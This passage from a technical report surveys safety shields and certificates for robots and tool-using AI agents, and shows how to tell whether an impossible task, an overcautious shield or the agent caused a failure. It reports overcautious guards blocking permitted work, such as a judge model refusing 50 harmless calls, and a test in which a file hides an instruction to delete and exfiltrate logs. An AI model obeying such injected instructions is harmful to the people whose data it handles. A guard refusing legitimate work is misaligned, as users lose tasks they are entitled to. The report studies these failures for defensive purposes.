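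This shield doesn't rely on the agent to be fair. Anand and colleagues prove that every shielded run from the winning region meets the specification if the template models the environment as an opponent. If the template models the environment as random, the shielded agent meets the specification with probability 1, including from some states where an opponent could have stopped it. If the agent chooses an unsafe action with certainty, blocking that action leaves it with none to choose from, so Anand and colleagues first give every action a small probability.

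A designer can also make the shield interfere as little as desired by lowering γ. For any fixed number of steps, a low enough γ keeps the agent's early behaviour almost as likely as it would be without the shield, except for behaviour that would make the goal unreachable. Lowering γ also makes the agent reach the goal later.

Anand and colleagues measured this trade-off with a robot in 383 randomly generated grids. They trained the robot to collect rewards in one region, then used the shield to make it visit another region repeatedly. A higher γ led to more frequent visits and lower rewards, and both effects were stronger when the regions were far apart. They also tried making the robot's choices more random. By the random-choice argument, a robot in these grids that takes every action with some fixed probability will return to the target region forever with probability 1, even without a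 shield. But it wandered there, so it visited rarely. At a similar level of reward, the robot with the STARs shield visited the region much more often.

A later version of *Follow the STARs* (2026) computed shields for a cooking game with up to 2.2 million states, which took about an hour. It also tested a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely, but not on any particular spot. The lander's state has eight continuous variables, but the shield modelled it as a 60 by 60 grid of positions on which each action moves the lander by one cell. In 200 trials, the lander reached its landing pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a safety shield designed to keep it from flying away or landing elsewhere, and 87% with the STARs shield. It needed 4,650 steps on average with the STARs shield, compared with 8,082 with the safety shield.

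The proof doesn't cover the lander because the grid doesn't correctly model how it moves. The 87% is an experimental result, and a different lander might do worse. Anand and colleagues write that to get a guarantee for such systems, a shield would need an abstraction that overapproximates the system for safety and underapproximates it for liveness. They leave this to future work.

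## Certifying that a goal stays reachable under a shield

To build a goal-preserving shield, a designer has to compute the states from which the agent can still reach its goal with the shield attached. A shield can only remove behaviour, so it can make reachable states unreachable but never the reverse. A safety proof for the bare system therefore still holds under a shield, but a proof that the goal is reachable may not. In the Start-A-B task, for example, the route from Start through A proves that the bare system can reach Goal. If an overcautious shield forbids "go" at A as well as at B, no permitted action leads to Goal any more.

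The computed set must also be an inner approximation of the states from which the agent can force the goal. Leaving out one of these states makes the shield forbid some harmless moves, but including any other state, such as B, lets the agent enter a state from which it can't force the goal.

### The backward recursion

The computation starts from the goal set G and works backward. In each round it adds every safe state where the agent has a permitted action whose possible outcomes all lie in the current set:

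W₀ = G,  Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ {safe s : Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ for some permitted action a}.

Post(s, a) is the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent needs only one action that works, but it must work for every response of the environment, as in the formula ∃u ∀w.

With the safety-only shield, W₀ contains only Goal. The first round adds A, because "go" at A leads only to Goal. The second round adds Start, because the agent can go from there to A. The third round adds nothing, because the only action left at B is "stay", which leads back to B. Even without a shield, B would never enter the set, because the environment can send the agent to Crash when it chooses "go" there.

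We can stop after any round and still have a valid inner approximation. From every state in Wₖ, the agent can reach the goal in at most k steps whatever the environment does. This is clear for k = 0. A state added in round k + 1 has an action that leads into Wₖ, and from there the agent needs at most k more steps. Stopping after one round gives {Goal, A}, which is correct but smaller than necessary. By contrast, stopping the backward computation for collisions early leaves some dangerous cells unmarked.

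Let W be the final set. In a state in W, the goal-preserving shield permits an action only if all its outcomes lie in W, so at Start it forbids going to B but allows waiting. The proof still holds even though this shield removes more actions, because the action that brought each state into W leads only to states in W, so the shield permits it. Anyone who later adds a second shield, for example to save battery power, has to run the recursion again.

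The round in which a state entered W is its rank, which also measures progress. Goal has rank 0, A has rank 1 and Start has rank 2. In every state with positive rank, some permitted action is certain to lower the rank. An agent that always takes such an action reaches the goal, but one that waits at Start forever stays at rank 2. The live groups of Anand and colleagues mark progress in a similar way.

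If the model lists an outcome that never occurs, this can only make W smaller, because it adds a condition that an action must meet. So this shield doesn't need an exact list of outcomes, unlike the shields of Carr, Junges and colleagues. But requiring every outcome to lie in the current set can be too strict when outcomes are random. Suppose "go" at A leads to Goal or back to Start, each with probability 1/2. The recursion then adds nothing to W₀, although an agent that keeps trying reaches Goal with probability 1.

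### Bounds on a grid

Tabbara and colleagues apply the same idea to continuous systems. In one example, a car moves at speed 1, can steer left, steer right or go straight, and has to reach a disc without touching a round obstacle. They divide the car's positions and headings into cells. For each cell and steering command, they simulate one time step of 0.3 seconds from the centre of the cell and draw a box around the result. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart nearby states can move in one step, determines the size of the box. Every state in the cell ends up in the box, so they treat every cell that the box overlaps as a possible outcome.

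Their method computes a number for each cell instead of only deciding whether the cell belongs to W. Let r be a function that is positive exactly in the goal set, and l one that is positive exactly outside the unsafe set. For a cell s, let r(s) and l(s) be lower bounds on these functions over the whole cell. The algorithm repeats the update

V(s) ← maxₐ min{ l(s), max{ r(s), min γV(s′) } },

where the inner minimum is over all possible outcomes s′ of action a, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. V(s) becomes positive if the cell is safe and either lies in the goal or has an action that leads only to cells with positive values. The values start at min{l(s), r(s)} and can only rise, so this computation can also stop after any round. A similar update with the best outcome in place of the worst gives an upper bound.

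The value also limits how long the car takes to reach the goal. Suppose γ is 0.96 and r is never more than 0.5. If V is 0.1 in the car's cell, the car can reach the goal within 39 steps, because 0.5 × 0.96⁴⁰ is less than 0.1. If l is the distance to the obstacle, the car also stays at least 0.1 away from it at every step.

If the two bounds leave any cells unclassified, the algorithm cuts those cells in half along their longest side and recomputes the bounds. It classified between 88.0% and 97.7% of the state space for systems with two to four state variables. For a bicycle model with five variables, it had classified only 11.5% when it ran out of memory on a laptop with 18 GB.

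The computation for the car took less than three seconds on a fixed grid of 1.7 million cells, and proved that the car can reach the goal from 57% of the cells. Tabbara and colleagues simulated the car from a random state in each cell in that 57%, and it always arrived within the predicted time. ROCS 2.0, an existing tool that also computes inner approximations, took 18 seconds at one setting and 1,443 seconds at a finer one, and certified a smaller region. A standard numerical solver took 8,046 seconds, and its result is not guaranteed to be an inner or an outer approximation.

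The proof assumes a car without disturbances and checks its position only at discrete moments. The car moves 0.3 units between these moments, so the proof does not rule out that it clips the obstacle along the way. A shield is simple to add because the lower bound stays valid when the maximum covers fewer actions. An action should count for a cell only if the shield permits it in every state of that cell.

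### Learned values

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the memory problem by training a neural network to predict the value of any state. If we change their signs to match the formula above, their update is

V(s) ← γ min{ l(s), max{ r(s), maxₐ V(s′) } } + (1 − γ) min{ l(s), r(s) },

where s′ is the state after action a. We can read this as a task that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If it ends now, the agent gets credit only for already being at the goal. Each update brings any two estimates closer together by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to a single solution.

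In the Start-A-B task, let r be 1 at Goal and −1 elsewhere, and let l be 1 in every safe state. The solution is 1 at Goal, 2γ − 1 at A, 2γ² − 1 at Start and −1 at B. With γ = 0.6, A has a positive value but Start does not, while with γ = 0.8 both do. In general, a state n steps from the goal has a positive value only if γⁿ is more than 1/2, so with γ = 0.99, states up to 68 steps away have positive values.

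Hsu and colleagues prove that for every γ below 1, the states with successful values form an inner approximation of the reach-avoid set. A larger γ gives a larger set, which under mild conditions approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. The theorem applies to the exact solution of the equation, but a neural network only approximates that solution and can overestimate or underestimate the values.

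The network sometimes predicted success from a state where the policy it had learned then failed. The rate of these false predictions was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tries to reach a target before another catches it. A shield that relied on these predictions would sometimes let the agent enter a state from which its backup policy fails.

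Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network as an "untrusted oracle", using it only to find candidate runs. Before the agent takes an action, the shield simulates what would happen if the learned policy took over afterwards. If the simulated run reaches the goal safely, it serves as the witness, and the agent may go ahead. Otherwise the learned policy takes over immediately, from a state where an earlier simulation has shown that it succeeds. For the car, this eliminates false successes by construction, provided that the simulator is accurate.

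When there is an opponent, one simulated win does not prove that the attacker can always win from that starting state, because it tests only one defence. In the game, Hsu and colleagues took starting states from which the attacker had won in simulation and tried 3¹⁰ different sequences of moves for the defender. In 33% of the cases, at least one sequence beat the attacker.

In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) check the learned result against all disturbances within given bounds. Their value function also avoids the shrinking effect of the discount factor, and Tabbara and colleagues use a version of it without disturbances. The check can run in advance for the whole set, or during operation for the states around the current one. They tested the method on a racing drone with 12 state variables and a simulated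 highway manoeuvre with 10, far more than a grid can handle.

### Certificates for random systems

When "go" at A leads to Goal or back to Start with equal probability, no action is certain to lower the rank, but the rank can still fall on average. If the agent always heads for the goal, it needs an average of 4 steps from Start and 3 from A. After one step from A, the expected number of remaining steps is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, one less than before. This expected number of steps is a ranking supermartingale, a function that is never negative and falls on average by at least some fixed amount at every state outside the goal. The existence of such a function proves that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1, since the function's average would otherwise eventually become negative.

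Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extend this idea to systems with unsafe states. To prove that the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least p, they look for a continuous function V with four properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every allowed start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
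- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), it falls on average by at least some ε > 0 in one step.

For p = 0.9, V starts at 1 or less and has to reach 10 before the system can become unsafe. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1 in 10 chance of growing tenfold. V also cannot stay between 0 and 10 forever, because it keeps falling on average until the system reaches the goal. The system therefore reaches the goal before becoming unsafe with probability at least 90%. By the same argument, the probability of success from a state where V is 3, for example, is at least 70%.

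Žikelić and colleagues train one neural network as the policy and another as V. A verifier checks the properties on a grid, using interval bounds and a safety margin that covers the states between grid points. If a check fails, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the training data, and training continues. The table compares the highest probabilities they could prove with those from a simpler method, which first proves that the system reaches the goal and only then considers safety.

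| Task | Reachability first | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

A second experiment began with policies that had received little training. With these policies fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% for the two-variable system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed for the pendulum. As with falsification, we cannot conclude anything from a failed search.

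For a shielded agent, the certified policy has to include both the agent and the shield. The method assumes that a small change of state causes only a small change of action, and a shield violates this assumption if it suddenly replaces one action with another. The certificate also covers only one agent, while the set W from the backward recursion applies to every agent behind the shield.

High probabilities make V hard to verify. For p = 99.9999%, V must rise from at most 1 at the start to a million at the unsafe states, and such a steep function requires a very fine grid. The logarithm of V only has to rise to 13.8. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses logarithmic certificates to verify probabilities this high. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach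 to continuous time and to tasks where the system must also remain in the goal. *VeRecycle* (2025) presents a way to recover guarantees from an existing certificate after the system has changed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce a candidate certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that depend on the specification. Suppose the agent stays at Goal once it arrives and earns a reward of 1 for every step there, with discount factor γ. Subtracting each state's value from 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, gives a supermartingale. In the random version of the Start-A-B task with γ = 0.9, this supermartingale is 0 at Goal, 2.44 at A and 3.19 at Start. One step from A lowers it to 1.60 on average. The theorem assumes that the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and that its expected arrival time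 is bounded, so a learned value function isn't a proof until someone checks the supermartingale conditions. Abate and colleagues checked them for small grid worlds and confirmed the results with a separate verification tool.

Checking the conditions requires the system's transition probabilities, which designers often don't have. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that samples alone cannot replace them. Suppose an agent at A reaches Goal with a tiny probability ε at each step and otherwise stays at A. Until the samples include a successful step, they look exactly like samples from a system in which A is a trap. A 95% chance of seeing a successful step requires about 3,000 samples if ε is one in a thousand and 3 million if ε is one in a million. Since ε is unknown, no sample size chosen in advance is certain to be enough.

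A known lower bound on all the nonzero probabilities solves this problem. Akshay and colleagues then estimate the probabilities and compute the expected number of steps to the goal in the estimated model. If the largest of these numbers is B and the total error in the probabilities is less than 1/B, the numbers are also a valid certificate for the real system. The number of samples needed to guarantee this may grow exponentially with the distance to the goal. The condition seems too strict in practice, since it failed for three of their seven test systems even though the certificate was valid for all seven.

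### A shield for tool-using language models

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) also builds shields from logs, but it certifies a limit on risk. Its agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to read or delete files. A few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write, describe the state. A state is unsafe if the agent has done something irreversible. The agent can always choose HALT, which ends the task safely and hands control to a human.

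For each state and action, Baheri and Wei list every outcome that might occur and use the logs to estimate how likely each one is. They then form a set C(s, a) of all the probability distributions compatible with the logs. If the logs contain n uses of the action, it has m ≥ 2 possible outcomes, and there are R state-action pairs, the distributions may differ from the logged frequencies by a total of up to

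β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every set C(s, a) contains the corresponding true distribution. If an action was logged fewer times than a minimum fixed in advance, C(s, a) contains every distribution over its possible outcomes.

The risk certificate comes from the recursion

Uₖ(s) = max over permitted a and q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′)Uₖ₋₁(s′),

where U is always 1 at unsafe states and 0 after HALT, and U₀ is 0 at all other states. After T rounds, U is an upper bound on the probability that any agent behind the shield causes harm within T calls. Operators can therefore replace the language model without computing a new certificate. The proof assumes that the chosen facts include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The logs can show that this assumption is wrong but cannot prove it right.

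A shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero. Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless", and use an algorithm that tries to forbid as little as possible. It starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the certified risk is within a chosen budget. It ranks removals higher if they reduce the risk a lot and affect actions that a goal-directed reference agent rarely uses. It also prefers removals that keep the goal reachable from the start state, but if none of the removals that lower the risk do, it takes the highest-ranked one anyway.

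This preference does not guarantee that the agent can complete its task. The algorithm may have to cut the last route to the goal, and in the extreme case it ends with the shield that permits only HALT, the one action certain to remain available.

Even when the goal is reachable from the start, the agent may later enter a state from which it can't reach the goal. Suppose we run the algorithm on the original Start-A-B task, with Crash as the unsafe state and a reference agent that always goes through A. Forbidding either the move to B or "go" at B reduces the risk to zero. Both options leave Goal reachable from Start, and the reference agent uses neither action, so the algorithm could choose either. If it forbids "go" at B, it produces the safety-only shield, which still lets the agent move to B and get trapped there.

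Extra entries in the list of possible outcomes can also make the goal check wrong. Baheri and Wei point out that adding outcomes is always safe, which is true for the risk certificate. But if the goal check follows the listed outcomes, an extra one can create a false route to the goal, for example through a write command that a server setting always blocks. Checking only transitions that appear in the logs would avoid this error, but the agent might still need luck to complete the path.

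In the experiments, the tasks remained possible under the shields. On a grid with a hazard in the middle, the shield forbade about half of all state-action pairs, and a competent agent still travelled around the hazard to the goal. In a simulated file system, the agent had to obtain confirmation and then write to a protected directory. For this task, Baheri and Wei used a simpler algorithm that never makes the goal unreachable unless it falls back to the shield that permits only HALT. The resulting shield forbade 4.2% of the pairs. They tested it with a scripted agent and with Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes, in 150 episodes each. In 39 of these episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out.

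| Agent | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The table shows the language models at temperature 0, where they always choose their most likely reply. The 3B model tended to change its permissions before it had confirmation. It improved because, when the shield blocked this and prompted it for another action, it obtained the confirmation. A shield that halted at the first forbidden action would have ended the task instead. The 1.5B model made the same mistake at the start of every episode but never recovered. The scripted agent's 149 successes behind the same shield prove that the goal was reachable from the start, so the shield did not make the task impossible for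 the 1.5B model. These successes don't prove that the goal was still reachable from every state the other agents visited.

The same logs could support a real goal certificate. It would need a second recursion,

Lₖ(s) = max over permitted a of min over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′)Lₖ₋₁(s′),

where L is always 1 at the goal and 0 at unsafe states and after HALT, and L₀ is 0 everywhere else. L is a lower bound on the probability that a suitable agent reaches the goal within k calls. It is valid whenever the sets C(s, a) contain the true distributions, so it needs no data beyond what the risk certificate uses. Extra outcomes can only lower it, as in the backward recursion. If it is positive in every state the shield lets the agent enter, the goal stays reachable.

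For example, suppose "read" has two possible results and obtained confirmation in half of 4,000 logged calls. With 96 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064. The true probability of confirmation is then at least 0.468, and an agent that can call "read" five times has at least a 95% chance of getting it. But if "read" had fewer logged uses than required, C would include a distribution with zero probability of confirmation, and the call would not raise L, however well it worked in practice.

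## Telling an impossible task from an overcautious shield

A shielded agent may fail to finish its task because there is no safe way to do it, because the shield blocked every safe way, or because the agent didn't take a safe option the shield allowed. These causes can look the same in a log. For example, a drone may hover outside a street because the wind is too strong, because its shield overestimates the wind, or because it has learned to hover.

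### Bounds on two sets

Let K be the set of states from which the agent can reach the goal safely without a shield, whatever the environment does. Let K′ be the corresponding set when the agent may use only the actions that the shield permits. K′ lies inside K, because a shield can only remove options. We rarely know either set exactly, but we can bound both:

I ⊆ K ⊆ O,  I′ ⊆ K′ ⊆ O′.

If the agent's start lies outside O, the task is impossible. If it lies inside I but outside O′, a safe way to complete the task exists, but the shield blocks it. If it lies inside I′, the shield still allows a safe way, but the agent has not taken it. This report builds the test from the definitions of the sets rather than taking it from a published source. Tabbara and colleagues compute both bounds on K, but for systems without a shield.

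| Start, without the shield | Start, with the shield | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| outside O | outside K′ as well | the task is impossible |
| inside I | outside O′ | the shield |
| inside K as well | inside I′ | the agent, or bad luck |
| inside I | between I′ and O′ | undecided: the shield or the agent |
| between I and O | outside O′ | undecided: the task or the shield |
| between I and O | between I′ and O′ | undecided: any of the three |

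Three variants of the Start-A-B task illustrate the test. Each is small enough for the backward recursion to run until nothing changes, which gives K and K′ exactly.

Suppose first that we remove the route from Start to A. The agent can then only wait or go to B, where the environment may respond to "go" by moving to Crash. Start is outside K, so the task is impossible, meaning that the agent can't guarantee success. A run from Start through B to Goal still exists, but it depends on the environment's choice.

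If the route is restored but the shield's model merges A and B into one cell, the shield can't distinguish the two states, so it forbids "go" in both. Start is inside K because of the route through A, but it is outside K′ because no action the shield permits leads to Goal. To show that the shield is the cause, we have to compute the bounds on K with A and B kept separate. In the merged cell, "go" may lead to Goal or Crash, so Start would be inside O but outside I, and we couldn't tell whether the task is impossible or the shield is overcautious.

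In the final case, the agent has the goal-preserving shield but always waits. Start is inside K′, since the agent could go to A and then to Goal, so the agent is responsible for not reaching Goal.

If outcomes are random, a guarantee may hold only with some probability, and bad luck becomes a fourth explanation for failure. Suppose "go" at A leads to Goal or back to Start with equal probability, and the agent has eight steps, enough for four attempts. Even an agent that wastes no steps fails all four with probability 1/16. One failed episode is therefore weak evidence that an agent does worse than the best policy, but ten in a row would be strong evidence, because the best policy would fail ten in a row with probability below one in a trillion.

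The verdict can change during a run. If an agent behind the safety-only shield goes to B, the test attributes the failure to the agent when applied at Start, but classifies the task as impossible when applied at B. Applying the test to every state the agent visited therefore locates the step that made the goal unreachable.

Inner and outer bounds also need different models. If an engineer computes O with the same exaggerated wind that the shield assumes, the drone's start may fall outside O only because of the wind estimate, and the engineer will wrongly conclude that the task is impossible. To prove that a real task is impossible, the model must include every action the agent has and only disturbances that can occur. A proof that it is possible can use a model that omits some of those actions, but the model must not add any, and it must include every disturbance that might occur. For the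 drone, the engineer could use the strongest wind on record for O and the strongest conceivable wind for I.

### Counter-strategies

A proof that a task is impossible has to cover every strategy the system could use, and there are usually infinitely many. A single counter-strategy covers them all. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines a counter-strategy as a strategy for the environment under which every run violates the specification, whatever strategy the system uses.

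When the route to A is missing, the environment's counter-strategy is a single rule that sends the agent to Crash if it chooses "go" at B. The agent can't reach Goal without choosing "go" there, so it either crashes or never arrives. Anyone can check this without trusting the program that found the rule. Once the environment's replies are fixed, only the agent has choices left, and an ordinary graph search confirms that no safe path leads to Goal.

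A specification can be unattainable in this sense even though some runs satisfy it. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) calls such specifications satisfiable but unrealizable. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes a game in which the environment sets its variables at each step, within its assumptions, and the controller then sets its own. For GR(1) specifications, either the controller has a strategy that keeps all the guarantees, or the environment has a counter-strategy that forces the controller to break at least one. In the mine-pump example, the environment's counter-strategy is to never let the methane clear once the water is high.

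The same method works when the shield restricts the agent to permitted actions. A winning strategy for the agent without the shield and a counter-strategy against the agent with it together prove that the shield is responsible for the failure. In the merged-cell variant, the unshielded agent wins by going to A and choosing "go". Any behaviour by the environment is a counter-strategy against the shielded agent, because that agent cannot reach the goal.

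A counter-strategy proves that a task is impossible only if the real environment can follow it. If we search for one in the model with A and B merged, we find the rule that answers "go" with Crash, but the real environment can't do this when the agent is at A. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) defines counter-strategies for robot abstractions in which an action can have several results. These counter-strategies specify the robot's configurations as well as the environment's inputs. An engineer should therefore replay such a counter-strategy on a finer model before concluding that the task is impossible, just as verifiers replay an abstract path to an unsafe state.

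*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement* repairs the specification by proposing new assumptions about the environment that would rule out the counter-strategy, such as "the environment never answers 'go' at B with Crash". Adding one can make the specification formally attainable, but the agent benefits only if the assumption is true.

Large counter-strategies are hard to understand. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes how developers played their intended controller's moves against the computed environment to see where it lost. One counter-strategy had 3,735 states, and the code for exploring it was too large to compile, so they followed it by hand in a text file. They knew the specification was unattainable, but finding the reason took much longer. Georgescu and colleagues argue that explicit assumptions help, because hidden ones make it hard to diagnose why a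 shield prevents an agent from completing its task.

### Three filters in a hallway

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three shields that all rely on a backup manoeuvre. Each one supervises a nominal controller, which pursues the task without regard for safety. The shields differ in how they use the backup:

- Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could follow the nominal controller for one short interval and then complete the backup manoeuvre safely. If not, the backup takes over at once.
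- The method called gatekeeper runs the same check for many possible switching times and accepts the nominal controller if any of them works.
- Backup control barrier functions change the nominal command as little as possible while keeping the robot in states from which it could start the backup manoeuvre immediately.

A robot in a simulated hallway has to reach a goal region. Its top speed is 1.5 metres per second, and an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 metres per second. The only shelter along the way is a pocket in the side wall. The nominal controller drives down the middle toward the goal. The backup manoeuvre is to enter the pocket and stay there, or to stay at the goal if the robot has already arrived.

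| Shield | Steps under the nominal controller | Average approved time before switching | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 0.06 s | no |
| Backup control barrier functions | 28.8% | – | no |

With gatekeeper, the robot hid in the pocket while the obstacle passed, then left and reached the goal. With the other two shields, it kept retreating to the pocket. Kim and colleagues attribute the repeated retreats to judging safety by the backup manoeuvre instead of by what the nominal controller would do next. A robot partway down the hallway may be too far from the pocket to get back in time, yet only a few seconds from the goal, where it would be safe. Model predictive shielding can't account for this because it only checks switching to the backup after 0.1 seconds, whereas gatekeeper's search extends to 10 seconds.

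A single success with gatekeeper proves that the task was possible from that start. The robot could have carried out the same commands without a shield, so the start is inside K. The other two shields therefore can't have failed from the same start because the task was impossible. One run is enough because the obstacle follows a fixed pattern. If its speed could vary, the run would prove only that the robot can get past an obstacle moving that way.

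The failures don't prove that the starts lie outside K′ for the other two shields. A nominal controller with better timing might have reached the goal under model predictive shielding, so by the test, the cause is either the shield or the agent. But the nominal controller was the same in all three conditions, so for this controller, the difference in outcomes came from the choice of shield.

The percentages are averages over five trials with random starting conditions, and Kim and colleagues give one yes or no per shield instead of the number of arrivals. Five arrivals in five trials would not rule out a much lower success rate, because a robot that succeeds from only 55% of starts has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Equally, five failures would not rule out a success rate of 45%. The trials also cannot show whether gatekeeper would succeed with another hallway or another backup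 manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper can behave almost like model predictive shielding if its search horizon is short or its list of switching times is coarse.

They also prove that whenever model predictive shielding accepts the nominal controller, gatekeeper does too, provided that its search includes the same short interval. The proof covers single decisions, and accepting more of them doesn't always mean completing more tasks. In a second simulation, a car on a highway reached its goal with all three shields, even though the nominal controller controlled the car for 100% of the steps with gatekeeper, 67.5% with model predictive shielding and 60.8% with backup control barrier functions.

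### What the bounds cost

Computing all four bounds takes a lot of time and memory. When Tabbara and colleagues refined both bounds on K together, the computation took about 5 minutes for a system with two state variables, 22 minutes with three and 32 minutes with four, and it ran out of memory with five. The test also requires a second computation for K′, which must be repeated whenever the shield changes.

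The outer bounds have to cover everything the agent might do. For O′, an action therefore counts in a cell if the shield permits it in at least one of the cell's states, whereas for I′ the shield must permit it in all of them. Tabbara and colleagues show that when the control input is continuous, trying a finite list of inputs still gives an outer bound, provided that the box around each simulated result is large enough to cover the results of the inputs in between.

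Tabbara and colleagues' discounted upper bound can also fail to prove that the goal is out of reach when an agent is stuck but not in danger. At B, the safety-only shield permits only the action "stay". If the safety function is 1 there, the bound starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ in each round, so with γ = 0.96 it is 0.96ᵏ after k rounds. It tends to zero but never reaches it, and only a bound of zero or less proves that the goal is out of reach. Their version without discounting avoids this problem. If the goal function is −1 at B, the bound there is −1 from the start. However, the computation can't stop early, because the undiscounted upper bounds are guaranteed only once the values no longer change.

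### Cheaper checks

To explain one failed episode, an engineer needs to classify only its starting state. If the environment is predictable, one safe run without the shield, in simulation, proves that this state is in K, and one successful run with the shield proves that it is in K′.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, apply this idea to coding agents. They took the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and added restrictions like those companies impose. In the strictest setting, the agent could contact only approved internet addresses, could not write to system directories and had no administrator rights. They blamed a model for a failure only if the task had a "solvability witness", a solution that passes the task's official check under the restrictions.

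For 50 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked. For another 32, the researchers wrote a new solution that complied with the restrictions. They classified the remaining seven as blocked by design. Six of these tell the agent to put files where it isn't allowed to write, and the seventh needs a file from a blocked website. Under the test, the restrictions are the cause in these seven cases, though a company may have good reasons to keep them. The evidence is a reading of each task's instructions, which takes the place of the outer bound O′.

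On the 82 tasks with a witness, the success rate of twelve agents still fell from 72.5% to 65.1% under the restrictions, mainly because more runs ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. A safe way existed in all these cases, so the agents had either not found it or not finished in time. Even repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In one task, which involves building the game Doom for an unusual processor, all 36 attempts under the restrictions failed, and no agent succeeded without restrictions either, but the researchers' own solution works.

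Davidovich and colleagues also found that the agent may have done the task without getting credit, a cause of recorded failure that the three-way test leaves out. Five of the official checks required details that the task did not, such as a program being in a directory where the agent could not write. After they corrected one of these checks, the success rate on that task under the restrictions rose from 0% to 80.6%.

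Replaying reference solutions takes little effort, and it predicted where the restrictions would lower the agents' success rate most. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, the rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A failed replay did not mean that the task was impossible.

Another easy check is to run the same agent behind different shields. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports such a comparison for several robots that have to reach their goals without colliding. One shield often made the robots stay where they were, while a less restrictive one consistently let more of them arrive. Neither allowed a collision. The robots chose at random among the permitted actions in both cases, so the difference came from the shields.

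Engineers can also count how often the shield leaves the agent with no permitted action. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a stricter setting permitted fewer actions, so the agent failed less often but got stuck more often. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) attributes some cases of getting stuck to the shield requiring an action to be safe under every belief in an outer approximation. But in one task, where the agent can't observe how close it is to a collision or to running out of fuel, it could get stuck even with accurate tracking, so getting stuck doesn't always mean that the shield's estimates are too loose. In that task, the only shield that never got the agent stuck let it fail in 3% to 4.5% of runs.

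The log of refused actions can help distinguish cases that look alike. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the STARs shield to language models that follow a company's written rules, and compares it with existing guards. In one task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight, which the rules forbid without an urgent reason. A guard called AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. An economy seat was available and permitted, so the agent could still have booked a flight with the guard in place.

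In another task, DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model as a judge, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches for flights. It blocked them because the user had not confirmed them first, but the rules did not require confirmation for those calls. The agent kept repeating the same three calls, so the log alone doesn't prove that the guard would have blocked everything. But the guard's mistaken reason applied to any call the agent could have made, so the guard is the likely cause of the impasse.

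When MENTOR blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one that would make progress, such as the same booking in economy class. On a set of banking tasks, these suggestions raised the share of tasks that a small Llama model completed correctly in all five attempts from 0% to 76%. The successes show that permitted solutions existed for those tasks, so the model, not the shield, caused its earlier failures on them.
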